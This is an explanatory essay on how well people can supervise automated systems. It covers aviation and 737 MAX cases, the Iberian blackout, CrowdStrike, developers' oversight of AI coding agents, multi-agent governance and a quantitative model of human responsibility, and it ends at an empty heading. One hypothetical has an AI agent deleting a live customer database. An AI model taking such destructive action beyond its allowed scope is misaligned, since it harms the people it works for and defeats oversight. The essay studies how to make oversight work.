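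### Does Bainbridge's argument still hold?

Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed Bainbridge's argument more than three decades later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and concluded that the problems remained. He cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

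Automation can hide a developing problem, as it did on one Boeing 747 flight. After one engine lost power at 41,000 feet, the autopilot made larger and larger corrections to keep the airplane on course. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the airplane entered a steep, spiraling dive. The pilots regained control only after the forces on the airplane pulled its landing gear out and slowed it down.

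On a cruise ship, a second mate took manual control after the ship began making unexpectedly large turns. He did not know that the captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea conditions into the navigation system and increased its steering limit. His corrections made the turns worse, much as the inexperienced plant operators Bainbridge describes made their problems worse. The ship leaned to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

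Supervisors can also fail to stop the damage from a slow system. In 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought that a gap had formed in the column of oil, which can happen when a pipeline crosses hills. They held to this explanation for more than 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them about the rupture. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil through the break.

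The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons, and the cleanup cost the company more than $1 billion. The operators had called in their supervisors, who accepted the same mistaken explanation. As at Knight, people noticed the first signs quickly but misunderstood them, and their attempt to fix the problem made the damage worse. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the diagnosis.

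Strauch also found evidence that automated systems had become safer overall. When Bainbridge wrote in 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. At the time of Strauch's review, the most recent fatal US accident involving a commercial jet was the Asiana crash of 2013. He thought better equipment, procedures, oversight and training had probably all contributed. Aircraft had also gained systems that warned pilots about mountains, storms and other aircraft early enough for them to respond.

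These improvements are compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because better automation can make emergencies rarer even if people remain poor at handling those that occur. Her proposed remedies also depend on managers. Strauch noted that the airline in the 2013 crash required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

### Automation bias

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. This bias can delay intervention, because a supervisor who trusts the system has little reason to look for contrary evidence. The paper also discusses "approval fatigue", in which people receive so many requests from an AI agent that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A system may then require human approval for every action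 even though the people approving exercise little judgment.

People do not always defer to computers, though. Bainbridge cited a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which operators let a computer make most assignments when they had little work, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another study she cited, performance got worse with a computer's help because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

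### The response time that Boeing assumed

The engines on the Boeing 737 MAX differed from those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

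Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Pilots could also disconnect the electric motor with a second set of switches, but they then had to adjust the tail by hand.

When Boeing assessed the risk of an unintended activation, it assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, act immediately to correct it and follow a memorized procedure if it continued. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that these assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

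The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation in a flight simulator and had called the condition "catastrophic". According to Fortune (2020), a Boeing employee wrote in November 2012 that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether the company should raise the risk rating.

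That was one pilot's response to an early version of the software, which Boeing later changed, but it still gave Boeing a reason to test the four-second assumption more thoroughly. The first automatic movement on each of the two flights that later crashed lasted 9 or 10 seconds. A pilot who responded in four seconds could have stopped it less than halfway through, while one who took more than 10 seconds would have faced its full effect.

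Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the tail's movement and not the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce. On the real flights, the control column on one side shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what these signs meant while flying the airplane.

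Three crews faced the problem, and each responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots corrected several movements of the tail before the captain switched off the motor that was moving it. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched the motor off again. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

On October 29, a different crew flew the same airplane out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

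On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently disconnected the motor soon after the second movement. But the tail was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, they briefly adjusted the tail electrically, which suggests they had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and the airplane dived and crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

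The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews' responses matched the assumptions in Boeing's assessment. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyze the accident pilots' actions. The report focused mainly on the design process. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a pilot response without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. CBS News reported that Boeing had acknowledged its assumptions about response time were wrong.

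On the Ethiopian flight, disconnecting the motor stopped MCAS but did not undo the movements it had already made. A designer whose time budget covers only stopping an automatic system may therefore leave a person too little time to recover.

### How developers supervise software agents

Software developers who use AI agents often check the work after the agent has finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week for professional work.

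The developers rarely watched agents live, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning as it worked. Some glanced at its logs or grew suspicious if it ran unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-task was unreliable. One developer found that new instructions did not get the agent back on track, so the developer had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Developers did more of their supervision before and after the task than during it. They restricted what agents could do, agreed on plans with them and divided large tasks into small ones. They discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other activity. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

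The code was hard to review because there was so much of it and the developers had not written it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often used shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that the code was correct if it passed its tests. Some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers also showed signs of automation bias when working with unfamiliar tools. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line but admitted to being "not a judge" of the language.

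Checking code afterwards can be adequate if it is not yet in use. A mistake may waste little more than the time needed to fix it, and the harm barely grows while the developer is away. But an agent that can act directly on a live system could delete a customer database, doing most of the damage in one step and leaving no useful time to intervene. One developer therefore kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

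Mitchell and colleagues argued that people need to assess agents' actions during a run, because tests and reviews of finished work cannot catch every error. They also warned that agents can produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. The interviews suggest that developers had already found live supervision impractical or unnecessary for much of their work. The two papers are not independent, because Samir Passi contributed to both and Mitchell and colleagues cited the interviews as evidence.

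The interview study is also small. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. They usually gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues thought might explain why the developers did so little live monitoring. The study provides little evidence about how people supervise agents that work for hours or can make payments. Interviews also cannot show how many errors the developers missed.

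### Can automatic limits replace a fast response?

A designer can avoid relying on human speed by giving a system automatic limits and stops. A limit on the total value of Knight's positions could have blocked further orders in less than a second. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped most of a $444 billion order before the trader noticed the mistake. Even Bainbridge, who emphasized the importance of operators, thought only an automatic response could deal with failures that develop within seconds.

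How much human speed still matters depends on how reliable the limit is. Suppose a limit keeps the loss from each fault to $1 million, but a fault that gets past it costs $460 million before a person can stop it. If the limit works 99 times out of 100, the average loss per fault is:

0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $460 million = about $5.6 million

Most of that average comes from the one fault in 100 that gets past the limit. If people could respond twice as fast, the average would fall to about $3.3 million. If the limit instead failed only once in 10,000 faults, the average would be about $1.05 million without any faster response, and responding twice as fast would lower it by only about $23,000, so a faster supervisor is hardly worth paying for when the limit is reliable enough.

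People still have to decide where the limits apply and keep them up to date. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but its order router had no equivalent. The router's price limit did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost almost $7.5 million. The firm made changes to prevent the same error on that system but did not broadly review its controls against mistaken orders. A supervisor might have reduced the loss in 2012 if the incident had unfolded more slowly, but a manager could have looked for the missing limit in the months before it.

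Someone also has to check that the protection is working and be able to override it when it is wrong. MCAS was an automatic function intended to make the airplane handle better, but a faulty sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly. A trading firm can shut everything down by disconnecting from the market, but the pilots had to identify the faulty function and disable it quickly while they kept flying.

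## What changes when automated systems depend on one another?

A supervisor who quickly shuts down a faulty machine can still face a large loss if the fault has already reached other machines. Those machines may belong to another company, whose supervisor sees the effects but not the cause. The time available to intervene depends on how fast the fault spreads between systems.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if they follow an expected, visible sequence, and complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is loose if people can pause the process, change its order or find a substitute when something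 fails, and tight if there is so little slack that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can act.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Assembly line: a fault is easy to find, and workers can stop the line while they fix it | Dam: the cause of a failure is fairly easy to follow, but nobody can hold back the water once the wall gives way |
| Complex interactions | University: one department's decision can have odd effects on another, but people usually have time to sort them out | Nuclear power plant: small faults can combine in ways that operators do not understand, while heat and pressure keep rising |

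Perrow argued that a system like a nuclear plant will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone is careful. He called such an accident "normal", even if rare, because it follows from the system's structure.

Perrow also thought that these systems need both local and central control, and that the two conflict. Because the interactions are complex, the people nearest the equipment need freedom to investigate and act on what they find. But tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone has to follow steps set centrally in advance. Perrow saw no way for an organization to do both at once. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, where the possible losses were greatest.

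Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied air traffic control, a California electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, which had few serious accidents even though their work was dangerous and closely linked. On the carriers, officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods, but the people with the most relevant skill took charge when work became intense. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations after seeing a danger. Long training in shared rules meant that people acting on their own still made compatible decisions.

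The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses inside an organization with an apparently excellent record, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. Aircraft carriers also have an advantage that many connected systems lack, because one navy trains everyone on deck and can order them all to stop. When a fault spreads from one company to another, often nobody has the authority to order everyone involved to stop.

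### How losses multiply

Suppose that each failure sets off m others on average, and each of those sets off m more. If S is the expected total, then S consists of the first failure plus m further chains, each with an expected total of S:

S = 1 + mS, so S = 1 / (1 − m)

If each failure directly causes an average of m further failures, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures in total, including the first. That total is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If each failure costs $100,000, the expected loss rises from $200,000 to $1 million. Once m reaches 1, the formula gives no finite total, and a single failure can spread until there are no machines left to fail.

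Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Weakening the links between machines lowers m, and this helps most when m is high. Reducing m from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the expected total from 10 failures to 5, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the total only from 2 to about 1.7. A supervisor can lower m by isolating a failed machine, but only if there is time before the next one fails. Otherwise m depends on what designers and managers arranged beforehand, such as spare capacity and automatic barriers.

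Experience can mislead a supervisor about m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, because many faults may end harmlessly before one spreads widely. Suppose m is 0.9 and the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. About 41 percent of initial failures then cause no others, even though the average total is 10, including the initial failure. The formula for this total also assumes that m stays constant, but in a real system each failure can put more strain on the remaining parts and make the next failure more likely.

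### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The blackout affected 55 million people, including a few in France (Bialek, 2026). It lasted as long as 16 hours in some parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. The panel published its final report on March 20, 2026. In its press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel described a combination of causes and called the blackout the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage.

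Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, relied on conventional power stations and shunt reactors to absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils, which control-room staff switched on and off manually. Wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less.

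Protective relays disconnect a plant if the voltage gets too high. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for its neighbors and can disconnect them too. The table shows how this developed. Its right-hand column is an inference from the panel's account of the available controls and how long they took.

| Time | What happened | What control-room staff could still do |
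|---|---|---|
| Evening of April 27 to the next morning | A plant in Andalusia due to run on April 28 became unavailable | Schedule a replacement |
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid | Reduce exports and switch on more lines to calm the swings |
| 12:22–12:32 | The swings died away, and voltage settled below 420 kilovolts (kV) | Switch on more reactors |
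| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage rose as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW) | Begin switching on reactors, with too little time to finish |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation | Nothing fast enough by hand |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Plants in Badajoz and four other provinces disconnected, removing about 1,650 MW | Nothing fast enough by hand |
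| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe and lost their links to Morocco and France | Prepare to restart the grid |

Staff had the most choice the day before, when they could still change which plants would run. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings, describes how Red Eléctrica replaced the missing plant overnight. After security assessments in the morning, its staff decided they did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review by EPRI, a US research institute.

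During the swings, staff switched on 11 lines and took other measures under a protocol that Red Eléctrica shared with the French grid operator. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) reported that damping, a measure of how quickly a swing dies away, rose from near zero to about 6 percent in the first episode and 4 percent in the second. EPRI estimated damping close to zero and considered the measures relatively ineffective. But EPRI measured damping during the swings, so damping could still have improved as they ended.

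The same measures raised the voltage. Lower exports left high-voltage lines more lightly loaded, and a lightly loaded line can supply more reactive power than it uses. Staff had also switched off some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use. With hindsight, the previous ten minutes were the last good opportunity to switch on the rest. At the time, though, the voltage was within its limits, and extra reactors could have pulled it too low if the swings had returned.

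Staff also lacked some of the information they needed. Modern Power Systems reported that the voltage on the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer disconnected. That was within even the 420 kV limit that other European grids use. The relay had responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warned that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks its effects.

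By the last minute before the Iberian blackout, a faster supervisor would probably have made little difference. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusted automatically could have limited the rise in voltage. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. EPRI noted that cutting demand can make excessive voltage worse.

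Perrow's theory only partly fits the blackout. He classed power grids as linear systems, yet in Spain a fix for one problem worsened another, and relays reacted to conditions that staff could not see. But the panel described a mechanism that engineers understand and said the remedies were already technically feasible, including automatic reactors and generators that respond to voltage. The accident therefore looks less inevitable than Perrow's theory suggests.

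EPRI reported that excessive voltage had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before April 28. Those disconnections were warnings, but they set off few others, whereas that day m in the formula apparently rose above 1. The panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on a normal day.

### The dispute over responsibility in Spain

The panel left liability to the national authorities, but the companies and the government had already begun to assign it. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blamed one group of generators for disconnecting incorrectly and another for breaking the rules on voltage control. A Spanish government inquiry published the same week also blamed conventional power plants, but it blamed "bad planning" by the grid operator as well, Carbon Brief reported.

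Red Eléctrica (2026) claimed that the final report showed no cause attributable to the company, and pointed out that the panel had not listed Red Eléctrica's scheduling of power plants among the causes. But the panel did list manually operated reactors, which Red Eléctrica controlled. A Red Eléctrica employee and three people from the Spanish regulator sat on the panel, although experts from two unaffected grid operators led it.

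The generators' record is also mixed. The panel found that several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and that some plants' relays disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Wind and solar plants contributed to the rise in voltage, but they were following Spanish rules when they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to output. The review that Iberdrola and Endesa commissioned from EPRI pointed to the grid operator's switching, tools and training, but EPRI stated that it did not assign blame.

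Some of the causes lay in the rules. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV in some circumstances, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that level. The regulator told the panel that conventional plants could miss their reactive power targets up to 25 percent of the time and still comply. The rules did not specify how quickly those plants had to respond and imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

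Red Eléctrica said its daily calculations assumed every plant would meet its obligations. A grid operator cannot run thousands of other companies' machines, so it has to assume something about how they will behave. Red Eléctrica could still have allowed for plants that fell short, especially if earlier disconnections had shown that some did. Fault records were missing, so the panel could not establish why some plants disconnected. ECO News reported in *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* that investigators had particular difficulty collecting data from other companies in Spain.

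### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the US security company CrowdStrike stopped computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analyst Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

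CrowdStrike later explained that a new type of detection rule used 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed because earlier rules had not needed the last piece. The July update did need it, so the program read from the wrong part of the computer's memory and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often one machine at a time. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program but not updates to its detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. A supervisor at an airline or hospital could therefore follow every instruction and still have the computers crash. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the machines and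 waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

This was mainly a shared fault, as when one supervisor's identical machines fail together, but it affected thousands of companies that had no control over one another. Some of them then had further failures. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking system could not catch up, and estimated its loss at $500 million.

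Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had failed to test the update properly and had installed it without permission. CrowdStrike replied that Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines because of its own technology and decisions, and that their contract capped damages in the single-digit millions of dollars. Vendors of AI systems use similar caps. In May 2025, a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence and computer trespass, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike must pay.

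Delta's supervisors did not cause the initial crash, but its managers had some influence over what followed because they chose the supplier and decided how much backup capacity to keep. Even if CrowdStrike is fully responsible for the initial crash, a court could find that Delta made the later losses larger than necessary.

### AI agents in different organizations

AI agents can also affect one another across company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government by researchers at the Gradient Institute, examines how this changes the controls available to the company that deploys an agent. It distinguishes three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the interacting agents.

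Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Suppose an insurer runs several agents that process claims together. Its staff can set each agent's permissions, inspect all the messages between agents and stop the whole process. They may still miss a fault that appears only when the agents interact, but they can access everything they would need to investigate it.

Under federated governance, several organizations agree to common rules or join a platform that sets them. For example, an insurer might connect its agent to a marketplace where repair shops' agents offer prices. The insurer can still stop its own agent, but it can inspect or suspend a repair shop's agent only if the marketplace's rules allow that. The repair shops may also benefit from an arrangement that costs the insurer money.

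In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents. If the insurer's agent deals with an unknown agent on the internet, the insurer can restrict what its agent shares or accepts, or end the exchange, but it cannot require the other party to keep records or correct a fault. Reid and colleagues argued that companies should distrust unknown agents by default and verify each interaction, but wider protection would depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as ways to establish an agent's identity.

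Each boundary crossed also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. Within one company, investigators can reconstruct a chain of actions if the company kept good logs. When several companies are involved, investigators may need records that some of them never made or refuse to share, much like the investigators in Spain. Reid and colleagues added that the system as a whole can cause harm even when no single agent is at fault.

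Because groups of agents can act faster than people can follow, Reid and colleagues recommended relying more on automatic limits on what agents may do. In the federated and open tiers, however, a company can impose such limits only on its own agents, and the largest risk may come from someone else's.

Their analysis is largely a forecast of how such systems could fail. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately built systems of cooperating agents. Most used agents internally, where staff or software could check the results, or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks. There is little evidence yet of how often failures spread between companies' agents or how large the losses would be.

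Reid and colleagues described entry into a new tier as the organization's choice, which makes it a decision for managers rather than for the supervisor on duty. But they observed that consumers' personal agents had begun to use services that companies built for human customers. A company can therefore deal with unknown agents without having planned to. The service's supervisor could block a suspicious account, but could not stop the agent behind it from opening another.

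## How much of the outcome does the supervisor determine?

A supervisor can have full authority to overrule a system and still have little causal responsibility for the outcome. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure that responsibility. The model calculates how much of the variation across a long series of decisions comes from the person rather than the machine.

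It measures variation as entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can do better than guess. A coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because anyone who always says "heads" will nearly always be right. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is:

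H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The person's share of causal responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that finally happens, and H(Z) is its entropy for an observer who knows nothing about the particular case. H(Z | automation) is the entropy that remains once the observer knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. The person's share is 0 if the observer can then predict the action every time, and 1 if knowing about the automation does not help predict it at all.

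Suppose a bank's fraud system examines doubtful payments and recommends blocking half of them. A clerk makes the final decision and follows the system 80 percent of the time, whichever way it recommends. Half of the payments still end up blocked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who has seen the recommendation can predict the clerk's decision 80 percent of the time, which leaves an entropy of:

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

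The clerk's share is therefore 0.72. It drops quickly as the clerk agrees with the system more often:

| How often the clerk follows the system | Clerk's share |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.72 |
| 95 percent | 0.29 |
| 99 percent | 0.08 |

The share differs from the proportion of decisions that the clerk changes. A clerk who overrules one recommendation in five has a share of 0.72 because the observer cannot predict which recommendations the clerk will overrule.

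### When the person has the final word

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that finds and classifies possible targets but lets a person authorize or halt every attack. The person and the machine receive different evidence, such as an optical image and an electromagnetic signal. Douer and Meyer assumed that the person is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is.

The result depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the person and the machine can each tell a real target from something that resembles one. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, the person's share fell below 20 percent. When it was more than three times the person's, that share was close to zero. The person could still overrule the machine in every case but seldom had a good reason to.

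When the person and the machine were equally sensitive, the person determined 40 to 60 percent of the outcome if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor. A poor machine adds little to what the person already knows, so the person relies on their own judgment even if it is not very good.

The person's share also rises when the designer and the operator have different priorities. A designer who wants to miss as few targets as possible will set the machine to classify doubtful objects as targets. An operator who is more worried about killing civilians then has reason to discount its advice. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, a large enough difference in priorities raised the person's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

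Douer and Meyer concluded that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because an organization can satisfy the requirement with someone who rarely changes the result.

### Testing the model on people

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a simulated factory. Each item appeared on screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic aid had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one.

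Half of the students saw lengths that overlapped heavily, which made their own judgments less accurate. Every student judged 100 items with an aid that was right 69 percent of the time and another 100 with an aid that was right 87 percent of the time. Afterwards they rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
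|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model ranked the four cases correctly, but its predictions were least accurate for the less accurate students who had the more accurate aid. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the aid too often. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and always followed the light, so their large share of the responsibility came from decisions that made the results worse.

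In a second experiment, another 30 students judged the same difficult rectangles using two aids that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other had a much lower threshold for showing a red light, so it caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65 percent of the intact ones. The students' measured share was 43 percent with the first aid and 85 percent with the second. The predicted shares were 12 and 73 percent.

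A designer who moves an alarm threshold can change how much of the outcome the operator determines, even if the operator's duties and authority stay the same. More false alarms make the operator's judgment matter more, but also add to the operator's work.

Across both experiments, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the predictions, but this is based on only six averages, and a high correlation is compatible with large errors. When a poor judge worked with a much better machine, the case that most worries critics of human oversight, people's measured share was more than three times the prediction. The participants were mostly engineering students, and they learned after every item whether they had been right, which supervisors often don't.

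### What the share leaves out

The formula can give strange results when a system always makes the same recommendation. Suppose an AI agent asks permission for every command, and its supervisor refuses one request in 100 for reasons the agent has no record of. Every request is a recommendation to proceed, so the recommendations don't help an observer predict which request the supervisor will refuse. H(Z) and H(Z | automation) are both 0.08 bits, so the supervisor's share is 1, whereas the clerk who also overruled one recommendation in 100 had a share of only 0.08.

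The supervisor accounts for all the variation in whether commands go ahead, but the agent chooses the commands. If Z instead means the command that runs, and the agent picks from 1,024 equally likely commands, H(Z) rises to about 10 bits and the supervisor's share falls from 1 to about 0.008. The supervisor's work is the same under both definitions, so a published share means little without a definition of the outcome.

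A large share also doesn't show that supervision is good. A clerk who ignored the fraud system and flipped a coin for each payment would have a share of 1. A clerk who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would have a share of 0, even though the clerk determined what happened to each payment, because an observer could predict every decision from the recommendation.

The share also doesn't measure harm. Suppose two clerks each overrule the system once in every 100 payments. One chooses which payments to overrule at random, while the other uses information the system lacks to stop the payments that would cost the bank most. Both have a share of 0.08, although the second may save the bank millions.

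Douer and Meyer acknowledged that the model assumes stable conditions and ignores time. A supervisor who tires during a shift has no single share, so an analyst would have to calculate it separately for different parts of the shift. Because the model ignores time, it can also give the same share to a supervisor who has to approve each action and one who can only veto it, even though an action goes ahead when the supervisor is too busy to respond only in the second case.

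### Could the supervisor have prevented this loss?

An inquiry usually concerns one loss, but entropy describes a long series of decisions. Counterfactual accounts of responsibility suit a single event better, because they depend on whether the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently.

Douer and Meyer discussed one such account, by Chockler and Halpern, which gives a person's responsibility as:

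1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own choice decided the outcome. If one clerk's approval lets a fraudulent payment through, N is 0 and the clerk's responsibility is 1. If three clerks decide by majority vote and all approve the payment, one of the others would have to vote no before any single clerk's vote decided the outcome. N is then 1, and each clerk's responsibility is 1/2.

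A clerk who follows the fraud system 99 percent of the time can therefore have an average share of 0.08 and still have full responsibility for a particular payment. The average helps a designer judge whether the clerk's job has much effect on the results. An investigator can conclude from the full responsibility for this payment that the clerk could have stopped it.

Counterfactual accounts can also include timing. If Knight Capital's staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, they could have prevented roughly $410 million of the firm's loss, but not the first $50 million, assuming the losses accrued at the average rate.

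A supervisor may be able to prevent a loss without having a good reason to act. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for a single event that help separate the two. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person rather than the system. The other scores how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time.

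In their example, one item in five is a signal that the person should accept, and the rest are noise. The system classifies an item as a signal. On that evidence alone, the chance that it is right is 72 percent. But the person has separate evidence that points strongly to noise and, by itself, would put the chance of a signal at only 1 percent. Combining the two gives 8 percent. Correct decisions earn 10 points, accepting noise costs 10, and rejecting a signal costs 20. The expected values are:

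Accept: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

Reject: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

The person rejects the item, which turns out to be a signal, and loses 20 points. By the first measure, the person supplied 79 percent of the information. By the second, rejecting the item was entirely reasonable because it was the right decision on the evidence.

Douer and Meyer raised the problem with a 2011 case in which the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorized trading. Its chief executive resigned because the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems. Although the warning was correct, ignoring it may have been reasonable, depending on what else the staff knew and how often similar warnings had been false.

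The reasonableness score changes with the units used to measure value, because it depends on the exponential of the difference in value between the chosen action and the best one. An option worth 0.24 points less than the best one scores about 0.79. If the units were a tenth the size, the difference would be 2.4 points and the same option would score about 0.09. An investigator would therefore need to justify the scale as well as the values, which is difficult when the losses include injuries or deaths.

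### What approval rates for AI agents show

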